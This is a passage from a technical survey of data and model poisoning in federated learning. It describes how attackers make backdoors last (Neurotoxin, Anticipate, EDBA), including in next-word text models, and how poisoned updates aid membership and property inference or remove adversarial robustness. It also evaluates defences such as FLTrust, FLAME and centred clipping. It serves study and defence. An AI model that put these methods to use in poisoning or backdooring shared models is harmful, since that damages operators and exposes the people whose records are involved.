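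Neurotoxin did especially well with a one-word trigger. After 80 attack rounds, a backdoor triggered when the user typed a skin colour lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for the ordinary attack. Backdoors with all three triggers outlasted the ordinary attack's when Neurotoxin avoided the most active 1% to 5% of parameters. But when it avoided the most active 45%, the backdoor lasted no more than 16 rounds, far less than with the ordinary attack, because too few parameters were left to learn it.

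In the image experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker relabelled images from one common class as another. The ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds. Neurotoxin's lasted more than twice as long, though the paper gives its lifespan as 279 rounds in one place and 405 in another. Main-task accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.3% by the end of the Neurotoxin attack and to 65.2% by the end of the ordinary one, so Neurotoxin lowered it about twice as much. Accuracy recovered to around 78% once the attacker left.

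The group also measured how sharply the backdoor's error rises when the parameters shift. On CIFAR-10, the rise in the steepest direction was about a quarter as sharp with Neurotoxin as without it. This fits the explanation that later training does less damage to a backdoor in quiet parameters.

These tests favour the attacker by letting it send malicious updates in consecutive rounds. The 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2% of the 22,000 that the server receives over the whole run, but because the server chooses 10 of 8,000 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 800 clients to average one malicious update per round. The forecast also depends on seeing the previous round's update, which an attacker who takes part only occasionally will usually miss.

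### Simulating the honest clients

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, let the attacker work out which changes will survive. Their attack, called Anticipate, simulates several future rounds before it sends anything. The attacker draws random batches from its own clean data to stand in for the honest clients, runs the server's averaging on the results, and repeats this for $k$ rounds. It then chooses the update $\Delta$ that minimises

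$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \ell_{\text{backdoor}}(w_{t+i}) + \ell_{\text{main}}(w_{t+i}) \right]$$

where $w_{t+i}$ is the simulated global model $i$ rounds later, which depends on $\Delta$. The two losses measure its error on backdoor and ordinary examples. If honest training soon undoes a change to one parameter, the simulation shows the backdoor weakening, and the attacker shifts its effort to parameters that hold their values. Neurotoxin relies on a rule of thumb for this, while Anticipate calculates it.

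Wen and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack schedule. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 10 per round, a malicious client took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, roughly what an attacker with two clients could expect. The server limited the length of updates. After 2,000 rounds, the last 1,500 or so without an attack, the backdoor still had a success rate of 60%, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack scaled to the same limit.

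Those figures come from a single run. Averages over five runs, covering the whole period after the last attack, give a fuller picture:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, rating tweets | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The gain is large on images. On Reddit it is smaller in absolute terms, although the rate nearly triples. The gain is slight on tweets, where the backdoor was the edge case about Yorgos Lanthimos. Main-task accuracy was about the same under both attacks in every task.

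Anticipate also beat Neurotoxin in this setting. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted longer than the ordinary attack's but took longer to plant. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to Neurotoxin, because the researchers had to estimate the busy parameters from the attacker's own data instead of the previous round's update. Combining the two methods slowed Anticipate without improving the final result.

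The simulation doesn't need much data. An attacker with 100 images did well even though honest clients had 500 each, but replacing the images with random noise did not work well enough. Larger rounds were a bigger obstacle, and 100 attacks were too few when each round had more than 20 clients. The attack also weakened as the clients' data became more uneven, because the attacker could infer less about other clients' data from its own. The simulation also needs far more computation than ordinary training. Simulating five rounds with ten clients filled 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the attacker would probably have to run it on a separate machine.

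### Separating the backdoor from the main task

An attacker can choose a trigger that interferes less with what the model learns from honest clients, instead of choosing where in the model to put the backdoor. FCBA, which Tao Liu and colleagues published in 2024, builds on the distributed attack. It gives malicious clients different combinations of the trigger's fragments, so the global model learns a more complete pattern.

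Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, optimise the trigger itself. Their attack, EDBA, looks for a pattern $T$ that makes the model's output on a marked image as different as possible from its output on the same image without the mark:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_x \cos\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of scores the model gives to each class, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way. Suppose a clean image scores (5, 1, 0). An adversarial pattern might change this to (5, 5.1, 0), which changes the model's answer but leaves the cosine at 0.83. A pattern that gives (0, 1, 5) lowers the cosine to 0.04. Zhaoxin Wang and colleagues argue that honest training on clean images will interfere less with a backdoor when the marked images' scores differ this much from those of clean images.

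The attacker recalculates the trigger pattern as the global model changes and replaces the old pattern when the two differ enough. It adds the pattern to a tenth of its images, gives them the target label, and trains with a penalty for moving far from the global model. Words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, so for text the attacker finds the positions that most affect the model's output and puts rare words there.

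When one malicious client out of 200 took part every ten rounds, EDBA had a success rate of 95.7% on non-IID CIFAR-10. In the durability test, the attackers left after round 400 and honest clients continued alone. The paper reports that EDBA's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the rates for Neurotoxin and a fixed pixel pattern gradually declined, but it gives no exact rate for that period. In a separate comparison without a defence, main-task accuracy was 93.2% under EDBA and 93.0% under Neurotoxin.

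The comparison with Neurotoxin is doubtful. The paper describes Neurotoxin as updating only the top 5% of parameters, but the method avoids those and updates the rest. In the paper's tests, a limit of 3 on update length cut Neurotoxin's success rate from 95% to 10%, although all the original Neurotoxin experiments used such a limit. If the description matches the code, the paper tested something close to the opposite of the original attack.

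EDBA's advantage over A3FL is also smaller than the paper suggests. The paper states that defences easily degrade A3FL, but its results show A3FL succeeding at least 99.95% of the time, both with no defence and under each of the six defences tested. EDBA's success rates were between 99.75% and 100%. EDBA did preserve more main-task accuracy under Krum, at 90.0% against 85.1%. Adding EDBA's triggers to A3FL also made A3FL's backdoor quicker to plant and more successful in later rounds.

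### How the attacks rank under common conditions

Each of these studies used its own number of attackers, schedule and trigger, so their figures can't be ranked. *BackFed* provides a fairer comparison. Dao and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious, gave each its own data, and had the server select clients at random. The attack began once the model had converged and ran for 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without it. For a server using plain averaging, the table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the number of rounds after the attack for which the rate stayed above 50%.

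| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST success | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA (generated trigger) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |
| A3FL (optimised patch) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| DBA (split pattern) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |

IBA came first on both datasets, and its backdoor still worked when the experiment ended, so its full lifespan is unknown. A3FL did well on colour photographs but worse than a plain fixed pattern on FEMNIST's handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small grey images, which leave less room for a sophisticated trigger. Edge-case backdoors worked much better on handwriting than on photographs.

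The lifespans of zero are misleading. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor peaked at 50.5% and averaged 46.6% at the end of the attack, so it was already below the threshold when the count began. It could have stayed at 46% for all 300 rounds and still had a lifespan of zero. *BackFed* describes edge-case backdoors as generally lasting longer than fixed patterns, but this measure can't confirm that on CIFAR-10.

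For images, Dao and colleagues measured main-task accuracy only in runs without an attack, so their ranking doesn't account for how much each backdoor lowers it. The EDBA experiments supply some of the missing measurements. IBA left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 88.7%, against 93.4% for A3FL. An operator might notice a loss of nearly five points, so IBA is a less obvious choice than its success rate suggests.

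The benchmark also casts doubt on how well the durability methods work in other settings. Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, which trains the model to represent marked images like ordinary images of the target class and unlike images of their original class. How well both methods worked depended on whether the malicious clients shared one training set. When each had its own data, the clients picked different parameters to avoid, and their combined changes spread into parameters that honest clients often update. An attacker who has hijacked several phones could still copy one dataset to all of them if the phones can communicate.

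How long a backdoor lasts can depend more on the circumstances of the attack than on the method. In *BackFed*'s Reddit test, attackers who controlled 10% of the clients used model replacement for 200 rounds to make the model finish "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The success rate was still above 95% after 200 attack-free rounds. In the *Neurotoxin* study, which also used Reddit posts, the backdoor from the ordinary attack lasted 11 rounds. That attacker had 40 rounds, a strict limit on the length of its updates, and a trigger made of words that honest users often type.

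## What other later exploits can a poisoned update prepare?

Some poisoned updates prepare an exploit without planting a trigger. They can make the global model leak more about other clients' data, or make it easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. Both kinds of attack can already achieve a good deal without poisoning, because every client receives a copy of the global model and can study it.

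### Finding out whether another client holds a record

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. If several hospitals train a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, and this alone reveals much about which records it was trained on. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained a neural network that uses a record's loss and gradients in several successive versions of the global model to estimate the probability that the record was in the training data. A client that does this is passive because it sends honest updates and only observes the global model.

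The active version adds poisoning:

1. The attacker takes a record $x$ and computes the gradient of the loss on it.
2. Instead of reducing the loss, the attacker increases it, with $w \leftarrow w + \gamma \nabla \ell(w; x)$. This is the normal training step with the sign reversed, and $\gamma$ sets its size.
3. The attacker sends the result to the server, and the next global model does worse on $x$.
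4. The honest clients train as usual. If one of them holds $x$, its training sharply reduces the loss on that record. If none does, little in their data corrects the error.
5. The attacker checks the following global models to see whether the loss came back down, and repeats the push every round.

Suppose the global model has a loss of 0.4 on each of two patients' records, so the attacker can't tell them apart. The attacker raises both losses to 1.0. If another hospital holds only the first record, the loss might then fall to 0.5 on that record but only to 0.9 on the other.

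Nasr and colleagues tested this with four clients, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to tell 100 records that were in the training data from 100 that were not, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Passive accuracy | Active accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, AlexNet model | 73.1% | 76.3% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, DenseNet model | 72.2% | 76.7% | 4.5 |
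| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 4.0 |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 4.0 |

Most of the leakage therefore comes from seeing the global model, and poisoning adds only a few points. The AlexNet gain is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports a passive accuracy of 76.7% with four clients, slightly above the active figure. The attacker also had considerable prior knowledge of the training data. For the hospital data, it trained its detector on 4,000 records that it already knew were in the training set.

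Accuracy would be less informative in a realistic search, where few candidates are members. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are in the training data, and correctly classifies 66.4% of members and 66.4% of non-members. The attacker would correctly flag 66 members and wrongly flag 3,326 non-members, so only about 2% of those flagged would be members.

### Stronger attacks on membership

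More recent work reports a much larger benefit from poisoning. In FedPoisonMIA, the attack that Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, introduced, the attacker gives the target records wrong labels and trains on them. If the global model still classifies a record correctly afterwards, an honest client probably holds it with the right label. To hide this, the attacker combines two gradients:

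$$g_{\text{mal}} = \alpha \, g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$$

The first comes from the mislabelled targets and the second from correctly labelled examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attacker chooses the masking examples one at a time. It makes the angle between its update and the honest ones as large as possible, but no larger than the greatest angle between two honest updates. Min-Max does the same with distances instead of angles.

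With IID data and plain averaging, FedPoisonMIA guessed correctly about 90% to 93% of the time on four datasets. Gradient ascent, the method that Nasr's group used, reached 73% to 83%, and a passive attack reached 58% to 64%. On the Texas hospital records, gradient ascent beat the passive attack by 18 percentage points, compared with 4 in the earlier study. Mo and colleagues used a simpler passive attack than Nasr's trained detector, which probably explains part of the difference.

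Two evaluation choices also make the new attack look stronger. The reported accuracy is from the best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without knowing the answers. In the main tests, the attacker saw every honest update. Without those updates, the attack's accuracy on the hospital records fell from 89.7% to 84.3%, still well above the passive attack's.

Robust aggregation gave uneven protection. The median reduced the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 75.3%, but on the hospital records the attack was slightly more accurate with the median than with plain averaging. Mo's group proposed a rule that discards the updates with the largest average angle to the others. This reduced the attack's accuracy to 71.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on the hospital records, so a good deal of information still leaked.

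The attack became less accurate when Mo's group kept one malicious client and raised the total number of clients from 8 to 30, because each honest client's data and the attacker's update had less influence on the average. The attacker must also see the global model again after poisoning it, and a phone that the server selects only once usually can't.

### Learning about a whole dataset

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a property of a group of training records, such as the racial make-up of the photographs used to train a gender-recognition model. The property can be unrelated to the model's task.

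*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) describes how a client can make the global model more sensitive to such a property. The attacker attaches a second classifier to its copy of the model and trains on both tasks together:

$$\ell = \alpha \, \ell(x, y; w) + (1 - \alpha) \, \ell(x, p; w)$$

Here $y$ is the ordinary label and $p$ records whether the example has the property. The resulting updates train the global model to represent examples with and without the property differently. Honest clients' gradients then also differ depending on whether their data has the property, which helps the attacker infer whether it does. The paper calls this attacker "honest-but-curious" because it sends correctly formed messages, but it changes what the global model learns by training on a loss that the server did not prescribe.

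Another approach needs only false data. According to the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), the attack in *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) creates a correlation between a label and the property the attacker wants to learn about. This could reveal how common the property is. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether another hospital's data includes 100 smokers or 900, and 30% of smokers have the disease that the model predicts. Without poisoning, the best guess for a typical smoker is "no disease" in either case, so the attacker can't infer the number of smokers from the model's answer.

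The attacker adds 100 invented smokers, all labelled as having the disease. If the other hospital has 100 smokers, 130 of the 200 smokers in the combined data have the disease label, and the best guess for a smoker changes to "disease". If it has 900, 370 of the 1,000 have the label, and the best guess stays "no disease". The attacker can therefore tell from the model's prediction which of the two numbers is right.

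An attacker may also want to know when a property appears in clients' data, for example when a hospital admits its first patients with a new infection. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), another survey, describes an attack in which a client distorts the model's decision boundary around examples with the property. When honest clients later acquire such examples, their training has to correct the distortion, so their updates reveal more clearly that the property has appeared. Far fewer studies cover these uses of poisoning than cover backdoors, so their effectiveness among many clients is much less certain.

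### Fooling other clients without poisoning

The standard way to construct an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that fools the model, is projected gradient descent. It changes the input step by step in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + a \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w; x))\big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a fixed limit so that people are unlikely to notice it. The calculation needs the model's parameters $w$, so a spammer who belongs to the system could refine a message on their own copy of a shared spam filter before sending it.

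In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured how much the copy helps by comparing a client with an outsider who had to train a substitute model. They also tested the main defence, adversarial training, in which clients add correctly labelled adversarial examples to their own training data. The table gives the global model's accuracy with 40 clients.

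| Data | Training | Ordinary inputs | Outsider's adversarial inputs | Client's adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| CelebA (faces) | Ordinary | 78% | 13% | 0% |
| CelebA (faces) | Adversarial | 78% | 69% | 18% |
| Fake News | Ordinary | 61% | 25% | 0% |
| Fake News | Adversarial | 61% | 61% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the copy made little difference under ordinary training, because the outsider's attack already worked almost every time. After adversarial training, the copy raised the attack's success rate by 47 points. The attacker did all the work on its own device and sent no poisoned update, so filtering updates can't prevent these attacks.

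Giving clients different models helps only somewhat. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had only its own locally trained model and targeted clients with different models. Without adversarial training, the victims' accuracy on the altered images was below 1% in every test, even with non-IID data. With a standard form of adversarial training, accuracy was 78% to 84% on IID CIFAR-10 and 45% to 49% on non-IID CIFAR-10.

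These figures are higher than the 30% that Kim and colleagues found, but Xiong's group tested weaker attacks. They let each colour value change by at most 8/255, which limits the total length of the change to about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, while Kim's group allowed 4.5. If both groups scaled their images the same way, Kim's attacker could make changes more than twice as large.

Xiong and colleagues argue that this threat is more practical than poisoning because it needs only one client, which may have already left the system. Their argument is persuasive for a model without adversarial training, because such a model has almost no robustness for poisoning to remove.

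### Undoing adversarial training

A poisoned update can remove the protection that an operator has gained from adversarial training. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used model replacement to swap the global model for one without this protection. On CIFAR-10, one update from one of 40 clients cut accuracy on adversarial images from 42.7% to 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 80.5% to 85.0% because adversarial training had been lowering it, so an operator who monitored only main-task accuracy would have seen an improvement.

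This test gave the attacker an unprotected model trained in advance by all the clients. A more realistic attacker has to make one from the hardened global model. Kim and colleagues propose that several malicious clients do this by training together on adversarial images labelled with the model's own wrong predictions. After five rounds, they switch to unaltered images to recover ordinary accuracy. Ten rounds removed most of the protection, but small groups of attackers had too little data and lost some ordinary accuracy.

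The median and a trimmed mean that dropped 5% of the values at each end both stopped the single-update attack. The group then spread the replacement over many rounds. Against the same trimmed mean, five malicious clients cut accuracy on adversarial images to 1.1% after 20 rounds. But with 40 clients, that rule drops only two values at each end, fewer than the number of attackers. The stricter settings in this comparison also dropped too few, such as eight values when ten clients were malicious. These results therefore show how the trimmed mean performs when an operator underestimates the number of attackers. The median largely resisted the attack unless more than half the clients were malicious.

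An untargeted attack that looks mild on ordinary inputs can leave a model much easier to fool. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, tested A Little Is Enough, an attack that shifts every parameter slightly. They used no more attackers than each aggregation rule is supposed to tolerate, though for the trimmed mean this meant 24 of 51 clients. On handwritten digits, the model's best accuracy on adversarial images fell from 92.8% to 46.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.0%. The contrast was weaker on pictures of clothing, where adversarial accuracy fell 19 points and ordinary accuracy fell 15.

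### Models that only look robust

Zizzo and colleagues planted a weakness in a model trained with Krum that the usual test doesn't find. Their malicious clients used defensive distillation, a discredited defence that hides the gradient an attacker would follow. During training, the clients divided the model's output scores by a "temperature" of 100 before turning them into probabilities. The model learned to compensate by producing much larger scores, and the clients then removed the division.

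If the scores for two classes are 300 and 100, dividing them by 100 gives 3 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Without the division, the second probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction in which to change the input. An attacker who restores the division gets the gradient back and can construct adversarial examples that work on the original model.

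On handwritten digits, the poisoned model scored 82.0% in the standard robustness test, almost the same as an honest model under Krum. Its accuracy was 0.3% once the attacker restored the division. But ordinary accuracy fell from 97.4% to 88.4%, which an operator might notice.

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) considered attackers who wait until they outnumber the honest clients in a round. The server selected 5 of 500 clients and took the median, so three malicious clients were enough to control the result. Attackers would have this majority in a little under a quarter of rounds if 35% of all clients were malicious, and in about one in 100,000 rounds if 1% of a very large population were. The attackers' distilled model scored 95.2% in the standard robustness test, against 92.0% for an honestly trained one, and its ordinary accuracy was only 1.6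 points lower.

There is less evidence for poisoning adversarial training than for backdoors. It comes mainly from these two groups' work between 2020 and 2023, mostly on small images and with large shares of malicious clients. It is also unclear how quickly honest adversarial training would restore the protection after the attackers left, whereas backdoor studies routinely measure how long the backdoor lasts.

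The server can detect the distilled model through certification, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a given limit can change the model's answer on a particular input. Using a smaller limit than in training, Zizzo and colleagues certified 91.4% of the digits they checked for the honest model and none for the distilled one. They then let the attacker know which digits the server would check and train the model to pass on those. The attack stalled at 500 digits after 72 hours of computation, and the more digits the model had to pass on, the more robust it became.

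## How well do defences work against both kinds of attack?

No known defence reliably stops both accuracy loss and backdoors. In the largest comparison so far, several rules that blocked most backdoors did little to protect accuracy, and the rule that protected accuracy best let many backdoors through on colour photographs. Nearly all of the rules did worse when the clients' data differed, and no rule can avoid that problem completely.

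### Rare data can look like an attack

Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter. For 80 of them the best value is 0, and for the other 20 it is 1. If everyone is honest, the best shared value is the average, 0.2. But suppose the 20 are malicious and pretend that their best value is 1. The best value for the honest clients is then 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any rule for combining them must give the same result, which will be off by at least 0.1 in one of the cases. More rounds of training don't help, because the updates stay identical.

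Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this. Let $f/n$ be the share of malicious clients, and let $\zeta^2$ measure how much honest clients differ, as the average squared distance between their gradients and the honest mean. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the honest clients' average loss $F$ still has a gradient of at least

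$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2 \ge c \, \frac{f}{n} \, \zeta^2$$

at the final model $w$, where $c$ is a constant. A gradient of zero would mean that training had reached the best model. If each client's loss in the example is half the squared distance from its preferred value, the squared gradient is 0.1² = 0.01. The malicious share is 0.2 and $\zeta^2$ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so $c$ is about 0.3. The limit vanishes only if there are no malicious clients or all honest clients agree.

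Defences can work better when the model is large. A network with enough parameters may be able to fit every honest client's data at once, in which case all the honest gradients shrink towards zero as training converges. A malicious update that stays large is then easy to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a suitable rule can reach the true optimum under these conditions, provided that the malicious share is small enough. But no model can fit every client's data if clients want different answers to the same input, as when two people finish the same sentence differently.

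Some aggregation rules mishandle rare data even when nobody attacks. Suppose 11 clients send −1 and 10 send +1. The mean is about −0.05, but the median and Krum both give −1, so the model learns nothing from the 10 clients that sent +1. Karimireddy's group tested this on handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and some digits much rarer than others. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Scores as low as those for Krum and the median correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

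The group's mimic attack exploits the same weakness. All the malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much weight. The copies match a genuine update, so the server can't filter them out by their content. If ten honest clients send −1 and ten send +1, a single mimic determines the median. The table shows accuracy at classifying digits when 5 of 25 clients were mimics.

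| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The group proposed bucketing as a remedy. It shuffles the updates, averages them in small buckets and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore a minority. The group used two updates per bucket.

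Bucketing can increase the share of malicious inputs, because one malicious client can spoil its whole bucket. Five malicious clients out of 25 (20%) could spoil 5 of 13 buckets (38%). *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle may group similar clients and leave the buckets as different from one another as the clients were, so the method can't guarantee an improvement in every round. An attacker can do the most damage in the rounds when bucketing doesn't help.

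### Clipping around the previous update

Centred clipping, which did best of the robust rules against mimics, comes from the same three researchers. Norm bounding limits the length of each update. Centred clipping instead limits its distance from a central guess $v$, usually the combined update from the previous round:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v) \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

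Here $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed. In the earlier example, four honest clients send +0.10, +0.20, +0.25 and +0.40, and a malicious one sends −10. If the previous combined update was 0.22 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the honest values stay unchanged and −10 becomes 0.02. The mean is then 0.19, close to the honest mean of 0.24. Ordinary norm bounding needs a limit of 0.4 to leave the honest values unchanged, so −10 becomes −0.4 and the mean is 0.11.

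The previous round also helps against attacks such as A Little Is Enough, which hide a small, steady push inside the random variation between honest updates. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1 - \beta) g_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the method averages roughly the last ten gradients, which cancels much of the random variation and makes it harder for an attacker to pass off malicious updates as normal variation. It suits hospitals better than phones, which rarely have recent gradients to average.

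*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) reported that centred clipping with momentum consistently beat every other rule tested. The choice of clipping radius, $\tau$, made little difference in that study, even across values from 0.1 to 1,000. However, the right value depends in principle on how much honest updates vary, and Karimireddy and colleagues later described setting it automatically as an open question. Their guarantee covers only up to 10% malicious clients.

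### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server that has no data of its own can only compare clients with one another. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed that the operator collect a small, clean "root dataset". About 100 examples were enough in their tests. They give the example of Google having employees type on Gboard to obtain such data.

In each round the server trains the global model on this data and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

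$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, and one at a right angle or beyond scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert} \, \Delta_i$$

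Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (−50, 0) and (60, −80). Their cosines with the server's update are 0.8, −1 and 0.6, so the second client gets no weight. Rescaling turns the third update into (0.6, −0.8), and the weighted average is (0.71, 0). The third client's update no longer dominates, but it cancels the first client's contribution in the second position. A malicious client can therefore still interfere with parameters about which the server's data provides little information. It can't make the combined update point against the server's update, because only updates with a positive cosine count. This deals with the weakness that Cong Xie's inner product manipulation exploits, as long as the server's direction is right.

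Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, taking one training step each time. The root dataset came from the same source as the clients' data. They also built an attack that used knowledge of every update and the FLTrust rule, and optimised it to do as much damage as possible. The table gives results on non-IID CIFAR-10.

| | Plain mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
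|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Error, Fang's attack on Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Error, Fang's attack on trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Error, attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor success, scaled updates | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On handwritten digits split evenly among clients, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious. Most other aggregation rules fail when a majority of clients are malicious. On a non-IID task, FLTrust had an error rate of 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the 100 trusted digits, which shows that the clients contributed a great deal.

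FLTrust requires the operator to know what representative data looks like, and it works less well as the root dataset diverges from the clients' data. This could make it unsuitable for a hospital network whose members joined because each sees different patients. Cao and colleagues also proved that the final error stays bounded however many clients are malicious, but the proof assumes that all clients and the server draw data from the same source. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root dataset examples, so with a million parameters and 100 examples it is far too loose to guarantee a useful model.

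### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed a defence against backdoors that needs no trusted data. Noise can wash out a backdoor, but it also damages the model. FLAME therefore removes or shrinks the most dangerous updates first, so that less noise is enough:

1. The server measures the angles between the clients' models and keeps the largest cluster, which has to contain at least half the clients.
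2. It finds the median length of the updates and shrinks longer ones to that length. If the lengths are 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 60, the limit is 1.6.
3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to every parameter.

The standard deviation of the noise follows a formula from differential privacy:

$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon} \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Here $S$ is the median length from step 2, so the noise shrinks as honest updates get shorter late in training. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more noise.

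FLAME lets the number of clusters vary from round to round because, if the server always sorted updates into two groups, an attacker could plant two different backdoors at once, and one would probably end up in the same group as the honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues don't expect clustering to catch every malicious client, since an attacker can make an update's angle and length look normal. They rely on added noise to remove the backdoors that clustering misses, and report that FLAME eliminated backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy.

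FLAME assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that most honest models point in similar directions. It does not address untargeted attacks, arguing that a server can defeat them by testing the accuracy of each submitted model. This is doubtful for non-IID data, because such a test also rejects honest models.

CRFL, which Chulin Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses clipping and noise to guarantee mathematically that a limited attack won't change certain predictions. In every training round, the server limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. If 900 of 1,000 copies classify an image as a cat, a small shift in the parameters can't change enough votes to alter the result. CRFL calculates a bound on how far a malicious update can shift the final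 model and certifies each prediction that a shift of that size couldn't change, but the certificate doesn't cover larger attacks.

### Finding attackers and repairing the model

Other methods use a client's history to detect whether it is malicious. FLDetector, as Shome and Eiers describe it, looks for clients whose updates over several rounds are inconsistent with their past behaviour. The server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and the latest change in the global model. An honest client keeps training on much the same data, so its updates should be fairly predictable. The server removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from its predictions. But FLDetector needs several updates from each client, and an attacker can also behave consistently. PoisonedFL, for example, pushes each parameter in a fixed direction throughout training.

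Removing a malicious client doesn't undo the harm it has done. The operator could retrain the model from scratch, but every honest client would have to repeat its work. FedRecover, which Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces this work. The server stores the global models and updates from the original training, then replays the process without the malicious clients. In most rounds it estimates what each honest client would have sent, and it requests real updates only occasionally to correct the estimates.

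The records FedRecover needs can be large. An update with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so storing updates from 100 clients over 1,000 rounds would take about 400 gigabytes. FedRecover also relies on the operator to identify the attackers correctly, and if nobody has noticed a backdoor, the operator has no reason to start the repair.

### Seventeen defences in one benchmark

Most defences do well in the papers that introduce them, where the designers choose the attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in FLPoison, a benchmark published in February 2025. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with IID and non-IID data and either one or several local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round, so the results are more relevant to a few hospitals training a model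 together than to millions of phones doing so.

Eight of the attacks aimed to lower accuracy. The table shows the global model's accuracy under each, averaged over the defences and the other settings.

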